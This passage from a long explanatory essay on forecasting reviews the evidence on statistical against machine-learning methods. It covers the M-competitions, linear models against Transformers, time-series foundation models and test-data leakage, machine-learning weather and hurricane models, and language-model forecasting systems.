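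Collins makes a similar case for COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Given one person who was later arrested and one who was not, COMPAS ranked the first as riskier 64% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor again compare this with a coin flip, and Collins replies that a score this accurate is useful information. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that a rule using only age and past offences does as well as COMPAS, which has a 137-question questionnaire. Collins says they should have recommended the simple rule, since it is free, open to inspection and probably better than a judge's unaided decision.

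Collins is right that a weak prediction can still improve a decision, at least for grades and hardship. There is much less to gain for the other four outcomes, where R² is 0.05, although R² tends to be low for yes-or-no events even when a model ranks people fairly well. But this argument doesn't favor complex models, because a school could get much of the benefit in Collins's example from the four-variable regression.

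## Deep learning for time series, 2017–2026

Even the best methods predicted little about children's lives at age 15. Shop sales, electricity use and road traffic follow more regular patterns, and in 2018 machine learning began to win open contests to forecast series like these.

### M4, M5 and M6

The M4 competition ran from January to May 2018 and covered 100,000 series, about 33 times as many as M3. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compared 61 methods. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*, Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, won with an error close to 10% below that of the main benchmark, an average of simple statistical forecasts. Smyl gave each series its own exponential-smoothing formula for its level and seasonal pattern, and trained a neural network on many series together to predict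 each one's trend. The runner-up used machine learning to weight an average of seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method.

All six entries that relied on machine learning alone lost to the benchmark, and five also lost to the seasonally adjusted naive forecast.

Machine learning did much better in M5, which ran from March to June 2020. Teams had to forecast 28 days of unit sales for 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores, using more than five years of daily sales along with prices, holidays and other events. The winning entry averaged several sets of boosted trees, and most other leading teams used boosted trees too. But *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that few teams beat the best simple benchmark.

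| Benchmark | Teams that beat it, out of 5,507 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 2,666 | 48.4% |
| Seasonal naive forecast | 1,972 | 35.8% |
| Exponential smoothing | 415 | 7.5% |

The 7.5% success rate is a little unfair to the contestants, because it counts 2,939 teams that submitted forecasts only during the practice phase and may have lost interest. If all 415 successful teams were among the 2,568 that submitted in the final month, 16% of those teams succeeded. Among the successful teams, 106 beat exponential smoothing by more than 10%, and only the five prizewinners beat it by more than 20%. The test covered four weeks at one retailer, so luck probably affected the exact order of the leaders.

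Another 257 teams had submitted forecasts that would have beaten the exponential smoothing benchmark but chose a different set for final scoring. The organisers blame misleading scores from the practice phase. Some of the rejected forecasts would have beaten the benchmark only by luck, since the average team submitted 16 sets.

M6 turned to financial markets, with 100 traded assets. *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) reports that participants found it very hard to beat the market consistently, and that their forecasts had only a limited connection with their investment decisions. The difficulty of beating the market fits the record of published stock predictors.

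### Learning from many series at once

The neural networks of the 1990s usually learned from one short series each. The M5 competition's data covered 30,490 combinations of product and store, with up to 1,913 days of sales for each, or about 58 million daily figures. A model that uses the same parameters for every series can learn from all of them. Forecasters call this a global model, and call one fitted to a single series a local model.

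Suppose a shop has promoted each of 100 products once and wants to know how much the next promotion will raise a product's sales. Sales are so erratic that an estimate from one promotion has a typical error of 30 percentage points. If the errors are independent, averaging all 100 estimates cuts the noise to about 3 points, but the average ignores any real differences between the products.

| Typical difference between products in the true effect | Error using the product's own promotion | Error using the average of all 100 |
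|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 30 | 6 |
| 40 points | 30 | 40 |

Sharing data across series helps most when the series are similar and each has little history, as in M5. The M4 series were mostly unrelated, which may be why Smyl's mixture of shared and separate parameters beat the pure machine-learning entries. Most of M5's leading teams used trees instead of neural networks, so the gain since the 1990s seems to have come more from sharing data than from any particular kind of model.

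### Transformers and the one-layer model

From 2019, researchers adapted the Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to long-range forecasting, such as predicting the next 720 hours of electricity use. A Transformer calculates how relevant each part of its input is to every other part and combines the parts accordingly. The paper on one such model, Informer, won a best-paper award at the AI conference AAAI in 2021. Autoformer, Pyraformer and FEDformer followed, and errors on a standard set of test data kept falling. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) argues that researchers then came to treat small gains on a few fixed data sets as success.

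Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) asked *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* and compared five Transformers with a model that has a single layer. For each future hour, it calculates a weighted sum of past values:

forecast for hour h = w(h, 1) × value 1 + w(h, 2) × value 2 + … + w(h, L) × value L

A model that forecasts each of the next 96 hours as a weighted sum of the last 336 has 96 × 336 = 32,256 weights, which a computer sets by fitting the model to past data. If it puts a weight of 0.5 on the same hour yesterday, 0.5 on the same hour a week ago, and zero on every other hour, and the two readings were 10 and 14, it forecasts 12.

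One version, DLinear, splits the series into a smooth trend and a remainder and applies a separate set of weights to each. The table shows mean squared errors for forecasts up to 96 steps ahead, where lower is better.

| Data | DLinear | FEDformer, the best Transformer | Informer | Repeating the last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.140 | 0.193 | 0.274 | 1.588 |
| Road traffic | 0.410 | 0.587 | 0.719 | 2.723 |
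| Weather | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.300 | 0.259 |
| Exchange rates | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.847 | 0.081 |

The linear models beat the best Transformer by 20% to 50% in most cases. Repeating the last value also beat it on exchange rates, which are close to random walks. Zeng and colleagues compared the best Transformer with the best of three linear versions for each test, which made the gap look slightly larger. The three usually scored about the same, but their errors ranged from 0.64 to 1.03 for exchange rates 720 days ahead.

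The earlier comparisons were misleading because the older, non-Transformer models in them forecast one step at a time and fed each forecast back in as if it were data, so small errors accumulated. Suppose a reading is 100 above its average and the gap shrinks by 1% an hour, but a model estimates 3%. The model forecasts a gap of 97 instead of 99 after one hour, and about 5 instead of 38 after 96 repeated steps. Most of the new Transformers avoided this problem by predicting all the future hours at once. When Zeng and colleagues built a linear model that did the same, the Transformers' advantage disappeared.

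*Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) found that linear models do well because they learn repeating cycles, and that they struggle with series that have no regular cycle. A sine wave shows why, since each value follows exactly from the two before it:

next value = 2 cos(ω) × last value − the value before that

In *SynTSBench*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on artificial data. On a slow sine wave, DLinear's error was practically zero, against 0.0135 for PatchTST, a Transformer from 2023. On an S-shaped growth curve, PatchTST's error was less than a thousandth of DLinear's.

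The linear model DLinear lost its 2022 lead over Transformers because the Transformers improved. One of them, PatchTST, groups neighbouring values into patches and applies the same parameters to each series separately. In *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026) tuned both models and gave them the same inputs. PatchTST's error was 11% to 20% lower than DLinear's on electricity, weather, traffic and solar power data.

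### What equal tuning does to the rankings

Every model has settings to tune, such as its size, how quickly it learns and how much past data it uses, and researchers often tune their own model more carefully than its rivals. In *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) gave five leading models the same tuning budget, training more than 3,500 networks on 14 data sets. The table compares the share of tests each model won in its original paper with its average rank with equal tuning. Five equally good models would each have an average rank of 3.

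| Model | Tests won in its own paper | Average rank with equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 50% | 3.21 |
| PatchTST | 88% | 2.93 |
| TimeMixer | 81–94% | 3.00 |
| iTransformer | 33%, or 71% after averaging similar tests | 2.93 |
| TimeXer | 86% | 2.93 |

iTransformer's two figures differ because four of the standard data sets are closely related recordings of the temperature of electrical transformers. Its developers averaged the four, which more than doubled its share of wins.

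Small changes to the test also changed the winner. iTransformer's clear lead in average error came almost entirely from one data set of brain signals, and without it the models were nearly equal. On six of the data sets, leaving out one forecast length at a time produced three different winners.

Unequal settings hurt the linear model, DLinear, in particular. Several papers gave every model only the last 96 values, although Zeng and colleagues had warned that DLinear needs at least 336. On the weather data, tuning cut DLinear's error by 15%, from 0.198 to 0.168, a larger improvement than many papers report for new models.

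Brigato and colleagues then built their own model by combining parts of PatchTST and iTransformer. It had the best average rank of the six models compared, but a statistical test found no significant difference among them. The new model beat iTransformer on 11 of 14 data sets, but with 15 pairs of models to compare, luck alone can easily produce one result that strong. Fourteen data sets are too few to detect small differences, so the test does not prove that the models are equally good. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026) extended the study to eight models and about 5,000 networks in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, and again found that slight changes to the set-up could change the rankings.

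Comparisons can be unfair even when all models are tuned equally. Moretti and colleagues found that some models described as new ways to process time also had a few parameters specific to each series, which readers often had to inspect the code to discover. They tested four models with and without these parameters, again measuring squared error 96 steps ahead.

| Model | Electricity, all parameters shared | Electricity, some for each series | Traffic, all parameters shared | Traffic, some for each series |
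|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeMixer | 0.180 | 0.151 | 0.463 | 0.464 |
| iTransformer | 0.154 | 0.139 | 0.409 | 0.435 |
| Crossformer | 0.146 | 0.141 | 0.512 | 0.540 |
| Plain Transformer | 0.151 | 0.136 | 0.392 | 0.417 |

Giving each customer a few parameters of its own lowers TimeMixer's error on the electricity dataset by 16%. That version slightly beats an iTransformer that shares all its parameters across customers, with an error of 0.151 against 0.154, but iTransformer wins when both models have separate parameters or both share them all. This change made about as much difference as switching to a different model. Separate parameters did not help on the traffic dataset, probably because road sensors resemble one another more than electricity customers do.

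Calendar inputs, such as the hour and the day of the week, also matter. Adding them cut PatchTST's error on traffic data by 7%. The published iTransformer results used these inputs and the PatchTST results did not, so papers that copied both sets of results were comparing different information as well as different models.

### Models trained once for every series

A time-series foundation model extends sharing to series from many fields. Its developers train it once on a large collection of these series, and users then give it the history of a new series and get a forecast without retraining. A shop with three months of sales could not train a large network but could use one of these models. Well-known examples are Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai.

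The original Chronos works much like a language model. It rescales a series and turns each value into a token that stands for a narrow range of values. It learns to predict each token from the ones before it. To make a forecast, it samples many possible continuations. Their median is the central forecast, and their spread shows how uncertain that forecast is.

Developers have reported gains of more than 35% over ARIMA and combinations of statistical methods, according to Olivares, Wolff and colleagues (2025). In October 2025 Amazon released Chronos-2, which can also use related series and outside information such as prices. Its developers reported that it beat earlier foundation models on GIFT-Eval and fev-bench, two large public benchmarks. The most recent comparison by outsiders, *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), tested 21 models on six data sets and found that foundation models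 had the highest accuracy on clean data.

Olivares and colleagues at Amazon reached a less favourable conclusion in *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models*. They used 15 data sets from M1, M3, M4 and a tourism contest, and kept the original forecast lengths, which some newer benchmarks had lengthened. ARIMA and a simple combination of statistical models did best on 11 of the 15. Overall, the statistical methods beat the best foundation model by 8.2% when scored on the whole range of possible outcomes and by 20% on central forecasts. These figures exclude TimesFM because its developers had trained it on M4 data.

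TimesFM, which had trained on M4, beat the statistical combination on all five M4 data sets, with an error 31% lower on the monthly series, but on only three of the other ten. Leakage would produce this pattern, though the M4 series may also suit TimesFM for some other reason. Chronos-Bolt, a faster version of Chronos, had also trained on M4 but beat the combination on only one of the five. All four of its wins across the 15 data sets were on yearly series. Those are usually the shortest, so a statistical method has little data to learn from and training on other series should help most.

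### How much leaked test data helps

Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026) argue in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* that held-out tests no longer guarantee that a model hasn't seen the test data, because developers train foundation models on the same public archives that supply it. GIFT-Eval was designed to keep its test sets out of training, while later benchmarks such as fev-bench assume that nobody can reliably rule out an overlap. According to *TSFMAudit* (2026), overlaps are harder to detect in time series than in other kinds of data, partly because data sets circulate under different names and in different versions.

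*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) recommends testing models only on data from after their training ended. This prevents leakage but does not show how much leakage inflated earlier scores, since newer data may be easier to forecast. For example, rainfall recorded at American gauges after June 2024 was easier for Chronos to forecast than rainfall from 2010 to 2014, even at gauges absent from its training data.

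In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) tested Chronos on 299 stretches of daily rainfall from gauges in its training files and 300 stretches from nearby gauges that were not, over the same years. They identified the first group by matching the rainfall value by value with the training files. Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges in its training files, because their rainfall was harder to forecast. After allowing for this, they estimated that training on a gauge could have improved Chronos's score by at most about 5%, or 6% on a more cautious calculation.

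They also added copies of series to the training data of six models and continued the training. A medium-sized Chronos had to be trained on an exact copy about 20 times before it forecast that series noticeably better. Other models needed between 8 and 80 repeats, and Moirai showed no effect after 320. Chronos's original training probably included each day of the rainfall records about once. TimesFM was the only type of model that clearly benefited from both near-copies and blends of a series, which fits its strong results on M4.

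Yang and colleagues' limit of 5% to 6% applies to one type of model and one kind of data. They cite an earlier experiment where training a small Transformer on closely related series from the same period changed its error by about 12%. Leakage can inflate benchmark results, but the rainfall test makes it less likely that leakage explains most of what foundation models can do.

Yang and colleagues also found that a standard accuracy score, a scaled version of the MAE, showed no difference between the models on their data. About 73% of the days were dry, so Chronos's central forecast was zero for most days. The 46-million-parameter version scored 0.6398, the same as a forecast of no rain at all. To compare the models, they had to use the score used to train Chronos, which measures the probability a model gave to what happened.

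### Which model for which data

Foundation models may also be fragile. *TS-Fault* tested models on damaged histories, for example by imitating a faulty sensor or a sudden change in how variables relate to one another. The model with the second-lowest error on clean data became the worst, and foundation models were the most fragile group. However, the test always scored forecasts against the undamaged future. That is right for a faulty sensor, but a real change in a market or power grid would also change its future, so the test penalises models that adjust their forecasts to such a change.

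The newest evidence supports machine learning most clearly for large groups of related series with useful outside information, as in M5. For long series recorded hourly or more often, such as electricity use and traffic, good neural networks beat a linear model when both have the same inputs, but no leading design is reliably the best. A user without the data or staff to train a network has good reason to try a foundation model on series like these.

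For monthly and quarterly business figures, the best-supported choice is still a combination of statistical methods. Chronos-2 might change that, but Olivares and colleagues did not test it. Yearly series may already be an exception, because Chronos-Bolt beat the combination on all four yearly datasets.

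## Weather forecasting with machine learning, 2018–2026

Formulas that fit on one line outperformed the first time-series Transformers. Weather forecasting already had far stronger methods, physics-based models that scientists had improved for decades and that agencies check against the real weather every day. Over roughly two decades, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) cut its errors in predicting where storms will go by about 75% for forecasts one to three days ahead, according to Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*. Weather is therefore the hardest test of the four-step pattern, because a new method had to beat excellent models that were still improving.

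### Equations and learned steps

A physics-based forecast starts with measurements from satellites, aircraft, balloons and ground stations. A computer combines them with its latest short-range forecast to estimate the current state of the whole atmosphere, which forecasters call the analysis. It then divides the atmosphere into cells, uses the laws of motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each cell will change over the next few minutes, and repeats this until it reaches day 10. The leading system belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It has 293 million grid points, uses 40 million observations a day, and takes 2 hours and 10 minutes to produce a ten-day forecast (Chen, Uebbing and colleagues, 2026, *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway*).

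A learned model still starts from the analysis but replaces the equations with a neural network. Its training data come from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather made by running one physics-based system over decades of old observations. Most developers use ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5. The years from 1979 to 2017, a common training period, provide about 57,000 six-hourly snapshots of the globe. Training adjusts the network until it can closely predict the weather a short time ahead, typically six hours, from the weather at one moment. To forecast further ahead, the network uses each prediction as its next input, so 40 six-hour steps produce a ten-day forecast.

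### From a toy model to daily service

In 2018 Peter Dueben and Peter Bauer of ECMWF published what they called a toy model, a neural network that made global forecasts on a very coarse grid. In a 2021 review, Martin Schultz and colleagues argued that deep learning still needed several fundamental breakthroughs before it could beat physics-based forecasting.

In 2023, Huawei published Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind published GraphCast. In its developers' tests, GraphCast was more accurate than ECMWF's best single forecast on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. This was a backtest on 2018, the year after the model's training data ended.

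ECMWF began running learned models alongside its own that year, so they could be compared on live forecasts. It also built its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), and put it into full service on 25 February 2025, reporting that it used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast than the physics-based model (ECMWF, 2025). On 1 July it added an ensemble version, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts whose spread shows how uncertain the outlook is (ECMWF, 2025). The table compares AIFS with ECMWF's physics-based model. The wave figure comes from Clare, Hahner and colleagues, *Implementation of AIFS v2*, and the rest from Haiden and Chevallier, *Forecast performance 2025*.

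| Forecast, several days ahead | AIFS against the physics-based model |
|---|---|
| Most temperatures, winds and pressures | Errors typically 5–15% lower |
| Rain and snow | About 10% better, worth half a day to a day of extra notice |
| Wave height (second version, 2026) | Errors about 10% lower |
| Position of tropical cyclones | Errors substantially lower |
| Strength of tropical cyclones | Errors generally larger |

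*Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that learned models lead physics-based models by about a third of a day in forecasting conditions high in the atmosphere. A learned model's six-day forecast is therefore roughly as good as a physics-based forecast for five days and 16 hours ahead. That lead is about as large as ECMWF's own lead over the national centres.

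The US weather agency, NOAA, followed in December 2025 with a single-forecast model and a 31-member AI ensemble. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that NOAA made the single-forecast model by fine-tuning a Google DeepMind model. Accounts of the ensemble's accuracy differ. WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* describes it as comparable to the physics-based ensemble while using 9% of the computing resources, whereas insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports an extra 18 to 24 hours of useful forecast. A third system combines the AI and physics-based ensembles, and it consistently beat both in early tests. Averaging helps most when models make different errors, as these two kinds probably do.

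### Two hurricane seasons

Google DeepMind also trained a tropical cyclone model on global weather data and the records of nearly 5,000 past storms. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that, on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. During the 2025 season, NHC forecasters consulted the model as storms developed, and afterwards the center scored it against other models on the same forecasts. The first table gives the average error in a storm's predicted position, in nautical miles (one is 1.85 km).

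| Position error, 2025 | Atlantic, 2 days | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 2 days | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 41 | 67 | 173 | 39 | 45 | 87 |
| NHC's official forecast | 49 | 81 | 169 | 41 | 53 | 112 |
| HCCA, a weighted combination of models | 53 | 87 | 162 | 43 | 57 | 121 |
| ECMWF's physics-based model | 65 | 103 | 175 | 54 | 71 | 136 |
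| NOAA's physics-based global model | 79 | 129 | 362 | 55 | 78 | 159 |
| Naive benchmark | 191 | 294 | 429 | 149 | 231 | 404 |

The naive benchmark uses only a storm's current motion and the usual behaviour of past storms. In the Atlantic, Google DeepMind's three-day error was about the same as the ECMWF model's two-day error, so its one-day advantage persisted in live use. The Atlantic advantage had disappeared by day five, although that result rests on only 59 forecasts. In the eastern Pacific, the model's advantage grew at longer forecast ranges, and its five-day error was 22% below the official forecast's. The official forecasters could see the model's output, which probably made their forecasts harder to beat.

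The second table gives errors in a storm's maximum wind speed, in knots. HAFS-A is a high-resolution physics-based model that NOAA built for hurricanes.

| Wind speed error, 2025 | Atlantic, 2 days | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 2 days | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 12.3 | 14.6 | 21.9 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 16.7 |
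| NHC's official forecast | 13.1 | 14.6 | 20.4 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| HAFS-A | 15.5 | 16.2 | 21.8 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 12.0 |
| Naive benchmark | 22.9 | 31.0 | 37.3 | 16.8 | 19.3 | 24.3 |

Here the model roughly matched the human forecasters in the Atlantic and trailed them in the eastern Pacific. The verification report and Google DeepMind's paper share two authors, but the scores are simple differences between recorded forecasts and the storm's final track, so there is little room for bias.

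A model that ranks first among a dozen in one season may have been partly lucky, so a second season is a good check. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) gives preliminary figures up to 6 September 2026 for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, compiled by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. The model's position errors were again the lowest, and up to 30% below the official forecast's at five days. On wind speed it was about as accurate as the official forecast, and HCCA did best.

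In October 2026, Hurricane Isaias struck Destin, Florida. According to *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026), the European and American physics-based ensembles forecast landfall too far west and at least 24 hours late, while Google DeepMind's ensemble was right to within a few hours three days ahead. This is one storm, chosen because the contrast was so large. The official verification for 2026 had not been published by early December.

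### Blurred maps

Most early learned models were trained to minimise squared error, which rewards hedging. Suppose 10 mm of rain is equally likely to fall on either of two towns. A forecast that names one town has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 200 if it is wrong, or 100 on average. A forecast of 5 mm for both towns always has an error of 50, half as much, but it describes weather that cannot happen. This is why first-generation models tended to produce overly smooth maps without the small-scale features of real weather, as Lang and Magnusson describe in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*.

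Developers responded mainly with ensembles, in which each member can show one sharp possibility and the spread among members represents the uncertainty. Google DeepMind produced 50 scenarios per storm in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. The second version of AIFS, which entered service in May 2026, also reduces spurious drizzle by limiting rainfall to physically possible values. Its single forecast is less smooth and slightly less accurate by squared error. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, accept the loss of accuracy because they consider the sharper forecast more useful.

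Smoothing also makes forecast hurricanes too weak. Lowry reports that in 2025 ECMWF's AI model predicted storms' strength worse than a simple climatology. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut this error to a third in a backtest on 2025 storms, but so far it applies only to the single forecast. Coarse resolution cannot fully explain the error, because Google DeepMind's cyclone model works on a 28 km grid and predicts strength well. Its developers say they do not fully understand why.

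### Record-breaking heat

A network trained only on past weather might forecast unprecedented weather badly. In *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, Landsberg and Barnes (2025) checked land temperature forecasts by Pangu-Weather and NVIDIA's FourCastNet for the northern winters of 2020 to 2025. Two-day forecasts were on average 0.26°C and 0.35°C too cold, respectively, and more closely resembled the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier. In nine-day forecasts, the hottest tenth of predictions were 0.34°C and 0.91°C too cold, while the coldest tenth showed little error. They also cite two 2025 studies in which physics-based models did better than machine-learning models on record-breaking events.

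Two 2026 studies dispute the conclusion that learned models are worse at extremes because it rests on comparing single forecasts. A network that minimises squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme, whereas a physics-based run simulates one possible outcome. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) corrects each model's forecasts statistically before scoring them. If a model always predicts 38°C when 40°C follows, the correction removes the error and the forecast is scored as informative. On this measure GraphCast and another learned model, FuXi, did best in most settings for pressure, temperature, wind and rain, including at record-breaking thresholds. This score measures how much information a forecast contains, but a person who reads the uncorrected 38°C is still misled.

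*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) avoids that objection by testing AI ensembles. These clearly beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on extreme heat over land, including record-breaking events, in every region and at every lead time tested. The result held after statistical correction of the physics-based ensemble, and station measurements confirmed it. For heat, then, the weakness seems limited to the early single-forecast models. The evidence for record winds and rainfall is not yet as strong.

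### Borrowed starting conditions

Learned weather models outperform physics-based ones but rely on data produced with them. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan note in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0* that the vast majority of learned models depend on ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis for training and starting conditions. Developers also usually score the models against ERA5, which is itself partly the output of a physics-based model.

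Chen and colleagues compared forecasts with wind measurements from 12 stations among the fjords of northern Norway. ECMWF's physics-based model had a typical error of 2.89 metres per second, against 2.94 for GraphCast and 2.96 for FourCastNet 3, a gap of under 3%. The learned models had an unfair advantage because they started from ERA5, which uses some observations from after the forecast's start time. FourCastNet 3 also had a disadvantage, because the comparison used only one random member of its ensemble.

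The dependence became a practical problem when ECMWF prepared its May 2026 upgrade. The upgrade changed how its physics-based system handles sea ice and the exchange of heat between ocean and air, which also changed the analysis. When Clare and colleagues fed the new analysis to the first version of AIFS, its errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%. This was distribution shift caused by the model's own operator, as with Google Flu Trends, but ECMWF caught it before launch.

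Chantry and colleagues tried two remedies using five months of prototype data from the new system. Training AIFS further on these data alone made it either overfit or fail to learn the new conditions. Mixing them with older analyses worked better. The retrained version beat the old one when both started from the new analysis, but its errors in near-surface Arctic temperature were up to 30% larger than the old version's had been before the upgrade. ECMWF expects more data to help.

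Researchers are also trying to forecast directly from observations. A model called Aardvark does this, and *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026) describes a similar project at ECMWF.

### Has any model decayed?

Haiden and colleagues found that the accuracy advantage of learned models over physics-based ones tends to shrink unless developers retrain the learned models on recent analyses. Pangu-Weather, whose training data end in 2017, is now slightly less accurate than the physics-based model it once outperformed.

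Much of the narrowing in Pangu-Weather's lead over ECMWF's forecasts seems to come from improvements at ECMWF. The center's November 2024 upgrade brought the largest single gain in its ensemble's upper-atmosphere scores since 2011, so the lead would have shrunk even if Pangu-Weather had stayed as good as before. Chen and colleagues saw no clear decline in GraphCast or FourCastNet 3 in the years after their training data ended, though they studied only wind at 12 stations up to 2022.

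Learned models also show hints of real decay. In October 2025 ECMWF's technical advisers noted a small fall in skill over 12 months for AIFS and several other learned models, which might reflect a less predictable year. The cold bias is more worrying, because it should grow as the climate warms. *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (2024) reports a test in which models started from simulated weather for 2049, in a world 1.5°C warmer than in 2023. Within ten days their temperatures over land drifted back towards the present climate. Retraining every year or two would keep the training data closer to current conditions, and it costs little compared with developing a new physics-based model.

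### Why the weather may be a special case

The laws that govern the atmosphere do not change, and the climate changes more slowly than a hospital's patients or a bank's customers do. Forecasters have decades of global data, far more than neural network developers had in the 1990s. Shared benchmarks such as WeatherBench 2 let developers compare models on the same data, and agencies score the forecasts against new weather every day, so a false claim of improvement is hard to sustain.

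Unlike traders or doctors, the atmosphere does not react to forecasts. A hurricane takes the same path whatever the National Hurricane Center publishes, so a model's forecasts do not become less accurate because people act on them.

Learned weather models still have a short record in live use. ECMWF has run them daily since 2023, but AIFS has been in full service for only 21 months and NOAA's models for one year. Google DeepMind's cyclone model has run for two hurricane seasons, and AIFS has been through one major change to the analysis it starts from.

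## Language models as forecasters, 2022–2026

Weather models learn from decades of measurements of one physical system. No such record exists for whether a government will fall by June or a company will go public this spring, so people have mostly answered such questions by judgement. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political and economic predictions in the 1980s and found them barely better than chance. Tetlock later identified a small group with real skill, whom he called superforecasters. Prediction markets also produce probabilities. Traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents implies a chance of about 36%.

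After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, developers began building forecasting systems around language models. To improve on existing forecasts, these systems had to beat superforecasters and market prices.

### From a question to a probability

Metaculus, a forecasting website, enters simple "template" bots in its own tournaments, and these show the basic method. The bot searches for recent news and gives a language model a summary, along with the question's background and the exact rules for settling it. The prompt includes instructions to note how much time remains, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes, plus a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The model then outputs a probability. The bot repeats this five times and combines the answers.

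Commercial systems do more at each stage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system from the start-up Cassi AI that splits the question into smaller ones, writes its own search queries and discards stale or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

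Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system from the start-up FutureSearch in July 2026 whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system took five minutes and charged $8, whereas a team of superforecasters would have taken weeks and charged thousands of dollars. It cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, though this agreement doesn't show that the forecasts are right.

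Averaging helps here as it did in the M-competitions, and different models are more useful than repeated runs of one model because their errors are less alike. The last step is usually recalibration, which corrects a habit of being too timid or too bold. The common method, called Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b, to past forecasts and their outcomes:

log-odds of final forecast = a + b × log-odds of original forecast

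One way to recalibrate a forecast is to multiply its log-odds by a constant. Multiplying by 1.5 changes a forecast of 60% to 65% and one of 80% to 89%, while multiplying by 0.7 changes 80% to 73%. In Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), recalibration lowered bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, a small but statistically significant improvement.

Up to mid-2025, the choice of language model mattered most, and simple bots built on the newest models reached the top five in Metaculus's tournaments. By autumn 2025, 34 of 39 developers in a survey were using such models, so the software around the model began to determine the ranking. The five best systems scored 5 to 11 points more per question than the same model without that software. New models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the gain from good software matched roughly six months to a year of model progress.

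### Start-ups and prediction-market bots

By 2026, prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket had grown from a hobby into a multi-billion-dollar industry, according to Astral Codex Ten. The sums on record for AI forecasters are much smaller. The London start-up Mantic raised $4 million in August 2025 (UKTN, *AI startup that 'predicts' world events emerges from stealth with £3m*, 2025), and Tech.eu (2026) still listed only that round a year later. Metaculus offers developers $175,000 a year in prizes (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026).

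Founders describe more dramatic profits. One told Astral Codex Ten that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another said their system was beating the stock market by 25%. Nobody outside the companies seems to have checked these figures. If the Kalshi story is accurate, luck is an unlikely explanation, because the chance of multiplying a stake 57,000 times through fair bets is at most one in 57,000. However, Kalshi has many customers, and those who lose their money are less likely to publicize their results.

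Beating the average Kalshi customer is also easier than beating a superforecaster. The founder did not expect to repeat the result, because the AI had already made the easy profits and people with similar systems were now competing for the rest. Competition of this kind also reduced the returns from trading on published share-price predictors.

### Early claims of parity

In 2024 Phan and colleagues reported that their system, 539, forecast slightly better than the crowd on Metaculus. Its Brier score was 0.0934 over 177 questions, against 0.0952 for the crowd. Metaculus lists several problems with this backtest. Before recalibration the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd, and the crowd's forecasts were not recalibrated. The system's searches may also have returned later information, since Google sometimes records the wrong date for an article.

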